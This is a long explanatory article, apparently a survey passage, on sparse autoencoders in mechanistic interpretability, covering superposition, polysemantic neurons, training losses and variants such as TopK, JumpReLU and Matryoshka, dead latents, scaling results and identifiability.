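# Sparse Autoencoders and Related Methods: Reading Human Concepts in a Model's Activations

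## Why activations are hard to read, and why a wider space might help

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The larger network computes with long lists of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. The autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches something a person could name, such as Korean text, court citations or apostrophes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024.

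A dictionary's entries can look sensible even when they describe the input text better than they describe what the model does with it. Most of the debate about sparse autoencoders and related methods is about how to tell when this is the case.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An activation is the list that the network produces at a particular point inside it while processing an input. A list of *n* numbers can be treated as a vector, an arrow in *n*-dimensional space, and most reasoning about activations uses this geometry.

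Today's language models are mostly transformers: stacks of layers that communicate through a residual stream, one running vector per token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, one layer is

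h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, ℓ numbers the layers, and h′ is the stream once the attention block has added its part. Every step is an addition, so the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have written since. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took apart with sparse autoencoders, that sum is 512 numbers long. Nothing in the 512 numbers marks which contribution came from where, or what it was for.

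The MLP block multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the stream's size. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. In the simplest version, the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Neurons are a natural place to look for concepts, unlike single coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If you transformed the residual stream with any invertible matrix and reversed the transformation in the weights that come next, the model would behave identically, but its coordinates would be entirely different. ReLU prevents this in the MLP because it acts on each neuron separately. This creates some incentive for a property to line up with a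 single neuron during training, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The more general idea is that a concept corresponds to a direction, which may or may not line up with a single neuron. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If several properties are active at once, the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction of length 1 and each a is how strongly that property is active. To read off one property, we take the dot product of the activation and that property's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

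One practical reason to expect models to store properties as directions is that layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while a property stored in a more complicated way would take several. Barez and colleagues find good support for directions for many concepts, but also a growing list of counterexamples, including properties that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings.

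A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, by hypothesis as a direction. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "anything a human understands", which would exclude anything a protein-folding network has discovered that chemists have not. They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. A latent is one unit of the dictionary that a method learns. Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes that the method has found what the model represents.

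### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

If every neuron matched one feature, reading a model would be slow but simple. Some neurons come close, such as those in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect curves and little else. But the same network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

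Mixed neurons seem to be the norm in language models. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2 percent) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. GPT-4 may have explained some neurons badly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many are mixed. Still, labelling neurons one at a time left most of them poorly explained.

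### More features than dimensions

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, so a network could fit in far more than 512 of them if it can tolerate a little crosstalk, called interference. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, which makes them polysemantic.

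Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They generated artificial data in which each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a tiny network to compress the list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss was the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

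With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how sparse the features were. When all features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, it kept four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

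The shift comes from a tradeoff. Representing another feature lowers the error on that feature but raises the error on the others through interference. Without ReLU, the increase always outweighs the reduction, so the network never represents more features than it has dimensions. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. A slightly negative b also removes small positive interference.

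Storing many features in a few neurons is easier than computing with them. In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network produced a useful approximation, and all of its neurons were polysemantic.

### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five feature directions have length 1 and point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees. The readings along all five directions, with each active feature at strength 1, are as follows.

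| Direction | Only 0° active | 0° and 144° active | 0° and 72° active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 | −1.62 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is active, a threshold of 0.31 is enough to identify it. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the direction at 0 degrees, with a reading of 0.69. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained do the same thing, but use slightly longer vectors to make up for the amount subtracted.

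When the features at 0 and 144 degrees are active together, each contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.81 to the other's, so both read 0.19, below the threshold. The direction at 72 degrees lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62, which is above the threshold. The scheme therefore misses both active features and detects one that is inactive.

The two arrows add up to an arrow at 72 degrees with length 0.62, which is exactly what the feature at 72 degrees would produce alone at that strength. No method of reading the activation can distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same two numbers. The only basis for choosing between them is an expectation about the data, namely that one active feature is more likely than two.

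Sparsity justifies that expectation. If each of the five features is active independently on half of all inputs, 84 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on one input in ten, the share is 20 percent, and at one in a hundred it is 2 percent. Some pairs also cause no problem. When neighbours such as the features at 0 and 72 degrees are active together, both pass the threshold and no other feature does. In the toy networks, features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room and side by side if there isn't, while features that never occur together end up opposite each other.

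Features overlap much less in a real model than in a plane, because a real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But many more features are active at once, and their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from fewer measurements than they have entries, to work out how many features can be recovered. At a fixed level of sparsity, that number grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though more features fit when they are sparser.

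The example also shows how a wider space could help. The activation (1, 0) is hard to interpret by itself. Rewritten in terms of the five directions, it becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is longer, but each position now has one meaning and most positions are zero. For a real model, Bricken and colleagues write the activation x as approximately b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, and fᵢ is the strength of its latent. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The pentagon example started with known directions, but in a language model a method has to learn them from the activations.

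### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but not whether it happens in large language models or on what scale. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of what they found would generalise. Their theory does fit some observations. For example, it predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more such neurons in its later layers, which detect rarer things.

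Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it even though nothing is in superposition. This failed attempt is one reason the group turned to learning a dictionary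 for an ordinary model after training.

The Alignment Forum post adds the example of a network that computes the product xy as (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. A neuron that tracks x+y looks mixed to anyone who tests x and y separately, even though the problem has exactly two features and two dimensions. An ordinary change of coordinates would recover clean features without a wider space. The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the mixing people observe.

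Whether large language models use superposition is still an open question in late 2026. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact. They point out that dictionary methods can return readable latents even where there is no superposition, and they cite work up to 2026 that finds MLP neurons more readable in their own right. Readable latents are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Researchers who accept the hypothesis have found that superposition also causes problems beyond activations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference in the connections between features as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single prompts to explaining a whole model.

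### From the visual cortex to language models

The idea of representing data with a few active units from a large set is older than language models. In 1996, the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field asked in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to small edges at particular angles. They used an algorithm to describe 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. The algorithm minimised the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. Most of the learned patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales, much like the edges that the real cells respond to. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, did not produce similar patterns.

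Their algorithm allowed for more patterns than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined that case. They could also compare the learned patterns with physiologists' existing measurements of the cells, an independent record that later work on language models lacks.

In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied the approach to superposition in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report on their work at the company Conjecture. They were mildly surprised that a one-layer autoencoder, trained on artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions, recovered the directions that had generated the data. The results on a small language model looked different enough that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

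Two larger studies followed in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. An automated rating method scored the latents as easier to explain than neurons or the output of older decompositions, though this advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons.

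### Readable, present, used

Someone who reports that a latent "is" the Korean-text feature may be making any of three claims. The latent may be readable, meaning that a person can describe when it is active and the description holds up on new examples. The information that the text is Korean may be present in the activations. Or later layers may use that information, so that changing it would change the output as one would expect from the description. Bricken and colleagues distinguished showing that a network has learned a property of the data from showing that it uses the property to produce a particular output. They left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

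Many neurons in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have one large weight and several small ones. Their strongest activations nearly all come from one feature, while their weaker activations come from a mixture, a pattern also familiar from real language models. Anyone who looks only at the strongest examples will wrongly conclude that such a neuron represents a single feature.

Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a known property in the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but Barez and colleagues hold that only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, can show whether the model relies on it. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry, that stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes might recover features the model itself cannot extract.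 They preferred an autoencoder partly because it is about as powerful as the MLP layer it imitates.

A model can also use a concept that people don't recognize. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. A researcher who never studied thermodynamics would see it rise both when the temperature rises and when two gases mix, and would wrongly conclude that it is polysemantic.

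Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active mostly on apostrophes, and weakly on some other punctuation. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than that of any other token, as expected if the model uses the latent's direction to continue words like "let's". But the latent is inactive on many apostrophes, including those in "we'll" and "don't", where other latents are active. "Apostrophe" is therefore too broad a name for it, which nobody would have noticed by looking only at the examples where it is active.

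## How a sparse autoencoder is trained, and its main variants

The sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023 has several known faults, and most later variants are attempts to repair one of them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The network has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write them as

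f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a vector of *n* numbers, and f lists the strengths of the *m* latents, where *m* is larger than *n*, often many times larger. Each row of the matrix W_enc acts as a detector for one latent. To compute a latent's pre-activation, the encoder subtracts the constant vector b_dec from the activation, takes the dot product with the latent's row, and adds the latent's offset from b_enc. ReLU then sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives the strengths. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, so the reconstruction x̂ is the weighted sum b + Σ fᵢdᵢ introduced earlier, with b_dec as the constant vector.

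Older dictionary methods search for the best strengths separately for each input, which Barez and colleagues consider impractical for modern language models. An encoder instead predicts all the strengths in one pass, but it can miss a combination that a search would find.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, L0, low, but this count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They penalize the sum of the strengths instead because it does have a slope.

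A small example shows how the penalty produces sparsity. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. The description with one active latent has the lower loss. This is true whether the model represents (0.6, 0.8) as one property or as two that happen to occur together.

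### One training step

Researchers first run the language model on text and record its activations at one chosen point, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The encoder turns each recorded activation into a list of strengths, the decoder rebuilds the activation from them, and the program averages the loss over the batch. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each of the autoencoder's weights, and the optimiser adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. The language model's weights do not change. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used batches of 4,096 activations and a billion tokens, or about 244,000 weight updates.

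In the original version, each step also keeps every column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. In the example, it could replace the direction (0.6, 0.8) with (6, 8) and cut the strength from 5 to 0.5. The reconstruction and the number of active latents would stay the same, but the penalty would fall by a factor of ten, and lengthening the column further would lower it even more. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the columns have any length and multiplies each strength by the length of its column inside the penalty, so this rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

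### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty falls when a latent switches off, as intended, but it also falls when an active latent gets weaker. Take a single latent whose direction is correct and whose true strength is *a*. The autoencoder chooses the strength *z* that minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. With a = 5 and λ = 1, the best strength is 4.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, lower than the loss of 5 at the exact answer, z = 5. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage.

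The formula subtracts λ/2 from every latent, and any latent below λ/2 becomes zero. If λ is 1, a strength of 5 loses a tenth of its value and a strength of 1 loses half. In *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured the effect on Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 percent as long as the original activations. Wright and Sharkey then gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor and retrained only these factors and the decoder, without the penalty. This lowered the squared error by about 9 percent and removed 24 percent of the damage that replacing the language model's activations with reconstructions did to its predictions.

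The formula correctly predicts that weak latents need the largest proportional correction. However, latents that were active more often needed more correction in the experiment, while the formula implies that how often a latent is active should not matter.

### Gated and TopK autoencoders

Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024, start from the observation that the encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strong they are. Only the decision needs a sparsity penalty. They therefore gave each job its own formula:

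f = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The part in square brackets is the gate, which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊙ means that each latent's gate multiplies its own magnitude. The two matrices have the same directions and differ only in scale, so the gate adds two parameters per latent.

A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope, so gradient descent can't train it directly. Training instead applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations and adds a loss term for the error in reconstructing the input from those values alone. Without that term, the penalty would push the gates shut. The term increases the compute for each training step by half, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the original autoencoders 50 percent more latents to make the comparison fair. The gated autoencoders still needed only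 about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, on language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their encoder keeps the *k* largest pre-activations for each token and sets the others to zero, a rule Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The main loss is only the squared error, so it doesn't reward weaker feature strengths. Researchers can set L0 directly by choosing *k*, instead of trying values of λ until they reach the sparsity they want.

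Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by freezing the choice of active latents and re-optimising their strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but showed no consistent rise or fall in TopK autoencoders. Even with corrected strengths, the ReLU autoencoders were still worse than the TopK ones. The L1 penalty must therefore also harm either the directions or the choice of latents.

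TopK has its own limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledged. It uses exactly *k* latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a word in a complicated argument. The dictionary also adapts to the *k* used in training, so reconstruction gets worse if many more latents are later allowed to be active. Adding a second loss term computed with 4*k* latents largely fixes this.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

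A threshold lets the number of active latents vary. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent has its own θ. A JumpReLU autoencoder is mathematically equivalent to a gated autoencoder with shared directions, so the training was the main new part. It replaced the L1 penalty in the loss with λ times the number of active latents.

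Because the penalty is a count, it provides no slope for adjusting θ on a single token. A tiny increase in θ changes nothing for almost every token, but across a whole dataset, a few pre-activations that were just above the threshold end up just below it. The squared error usually rises a little because those latents are gone, and the penalty falls because fewer are active. The average loss therefore has a slope, which training estimates from pre-activations in a narrow window around θ. Training raises the threshold when the borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more.

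On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than gated autoencoders at every level of sparsity, and as well as or slightly better than TopK autoencoders. But with JumpReLU, λ controls L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular sparsity takes several training runs.

BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the *B* × *k* largest pre-activations across a batch of *B* tokens, so tokens have *k* active latents on average, but each can have more or fewer. In their experiments, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few were the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

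The table applies the rules to two made-up tokens and a dictionary of five latents. All the JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, and *k* is 2.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.6 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| ReLU, offsets lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
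| TopK | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose the values of 0.3 and below are only interference from other features. Plain ReLU keeps them. Lowering the offsets removes them but makes every remaining value 0.5 too small. JumpReLU removes them without changing the rest. TopK keeps exactly two latents per token, so it drops a real one from token A and keeps a spurious one for token B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the ten values, which here gives the same result as JumpReLU.

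### Matryoshka autoencoders

These rules all change how latents switch on, but training still favours descriptions with few active latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this distorts the dictionary, increasingly so as it grows. Where a small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation, a large one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and no general one. A large dictionary can also learn a single latent for "red triangle" instead of one for red and one for triangles, much as (0.6, 0.8) was favoured over (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier example. In a related fault, called absorption, the dictionary keeps a general latent, but that latent is inactive wherever a more specific one activates in its place.

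Their remedy takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the latents up to a certain position:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

The loss also includes a small term for latents that never become active. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct every activation as well as they can on their own. If the punctuation latent is among them, it must activate on commas even when there is a comma latent at position 40,000, because the smallest reconstruction excludes that later latent and would otherwise get commas wrong. Later latents can still represent narrower concepts, such as commas.

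A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than an ordinary sparse autoencoder and takes about 50 percent longer to train. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, it explained 70 percent of the variance, against 72 percent for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, but its measured absorption rate was 0.05 instead of 0.49. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested losses still do not guarantee that separate training runs will learn the same latents.

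### Dead latents

Some latents become inactive on every input. A latent that is inactive on a token adds nothing to the reconstruction, so that token gives no signal for changing the latent's weights, and a latent that is inactive on every token tends to stay that way. These dead latents take up memory and compute, and they leave the dictionary with fewer usable latents than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could die without countermeasures.

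Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead latents, using examples that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead set the encoder's starting weights to the transpose of the decoder's, so that each detector initially points along its own dictionary direction, and added an auxiliary loss. To compute this loss, they used the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the normal reconstruction. The squared difference between that error and its reconstruction is added to the main loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This gives dead latents a training signal towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is missing.

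A dictionary can have far fewer working latents than total latents. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which about 2, 35 and 65 percent, respectively, were dead. The largest dictionary of Gao and colleagues had 16 million latents, of which 7 percent were dead. This left about 15 million working latents, more than the roughly 12 million in the 34-million-latent dictionary. Both groups counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens, so a working latent for something extremely rare could also be counted as dead.

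### Choosing a size and a sparsity

The usual score for a reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (total squared error) / (total squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Explained variance is 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. It weighs errors by their size, regardless of how the model uses the missing information. Suppose an activation has one component with a variance of 99 and another with a variance of 1, and only the smaller one affects the next word. A reconstruction that keeps the large component and loses the small one scores 0.99, even though it has lost all the information that affects the next word.

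For this reason, researchers usually also put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Dictionaries with similar explained variance can differ on this measure. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 80 or 160 active latents per token on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The choice had little effect on explained variance, but the model's predictions generally degraded less with 160.

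No formula gives the right dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary must be to include a latent for it. But a larger dictionary also divides common concepts more finely. Choosing L0 involves a similar tradeoff. When Gao and colleagues allowed more active latents on GPT-2, simple token patterns described the latents less well, but single latents matched known properties better, up to a point.

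In practice, people often train or download several dictionaries and compare them. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for *k*. Gemma Scope 2, a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, comes in three levels of sparsity, with targets of 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150 active latents. For one part of the set, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google DeepMind generally recommends dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents, though a version with a million is available.

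### How far the method has been scaled

Early dictionaries were trained on small models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the L1 version to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token. To plan the largest run, the group measured how the loss fell with compute in smaller runs. The loss approximately followed a power law, and as compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

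Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They also fitted a formula for the remaining error, as a share of the variance, for dictionaries with *n* latents and *k* active ones:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32 this simplifies to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. Doubling the dictionary removes about 11 percent of the first term. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the total error from about 0.36 to 0.30. The 0.20 is a floor that does not depend on *n*, so under this formula 32 active latents would leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained with a dictionary of any size. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that such a floor should exist. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise,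 that would take more than a few directions to capture.

How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. On a common scale, where zero is the model's performance with the real activations deleted, GPT-4 kept 98.2 percent of its performance when reconstructions replaced those activations. But deleting the activations damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. On a more demanding scale, which compares models by training compute, GPT-4 with the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

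Later work has focused more on covering whole models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. The company said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

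He and colleagues compare it with two sets of sparse autoencoders from 2026, Qwen-Scope and their own. Qwen-Scope covers the residual streams of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Their set adds the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks for two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and some layers of a third. The dictionaries in both sets are far smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

| Language model | Year | Latents per dictionary | Rule |
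|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 1, 4 and 34 million | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | up to 16 million | TopK |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 2026 | 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU |

### Current practice, and the limits of better reconstruction

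According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. For models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, most published work uses JumpReLU or TopK. JumpReLU tends to reconstruct best if there is time to tune it, while TopK suits smaller budgets. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK and uses a fixed threshold afterwards. Gemma Scope 2 combined JumpReLU with a version of the Matryoshka loss.

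Each step from L1 to JumpReLU and BatchTopK improved the reconstruction at a given sparsity, but Barez and colleagues conclude that such gains do not reliably carry over to the tasks people want dictionaries for. Part of the reason is that a dictionary can score well without being meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary so large that it has a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but it would reveal nothing, because each latent would be a copy of one activation. Real dictionaries are far smaller, but "red triangle" latents do the same thing to a lesser degree, improving the score by memorising a combination.

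An autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately does not always preserve the model's predictions better. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels that Bussmann and colleagues tried, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct slightly worse than BatchTopK ones, yet they did better when Bussmann and colleagues tested how well researchers could remove one concept without disturbing others.

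The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally did better on their tests, one of which looks for the single latent that best matches a known property, such as the language of a text. In the Matryoshka study, most variants other than Matryoshka often got worse on practical tasks, such as removing a concept, as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for the best match, but a concept is harder to remove when it is spread over many latents.

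Some reported differences between variants may also be due to chance. Two runs of the same variant on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries, and Barez and colleagues found that few comparisons had rigorously accounted for this.

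## Theory and synthetic data: when the true features can be recovered

If two training runs on the same activations learn different dictionaries, at least one has missed some of the model's features, and perhaps both have. Even if the superposition hypothesis is exactly right, and every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, training may not find those directions. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether only one set of directions fits the data. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers study the question with proofs and with synthetic activations that they build from directions they choose.

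### When a sparse description is unique

The problem is easier when the directions are already known and only the active ones must be found. The answer is unique if the directions overlap little and few are active at once. If μ is the largest absolute dot product between any two of the directions, a classical theorem guarantees that a description using fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 directions is the unique sparsest one. The pentagon has μ = 0.81, so the limit is 1.1 and the theorem covers only one active feature. This fits the earlier example, in which two active features looked exactly like a single weak one.

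Another condition, the restricted isometry property, concerns whole combinations of directions instead of pairs:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here the columns of D are the directions, z is any list of strengths with few nonzero entries, and δ is a small number. The condition holds if no sparse combination comes close to cancelling out. In the pentagon, activating the features at 0 and 144 degrees with strength 1 each gives ‖z‖² = 2, but the squared length of their sum is only 0.38, so δ must be at least 0.81, which is far too large.

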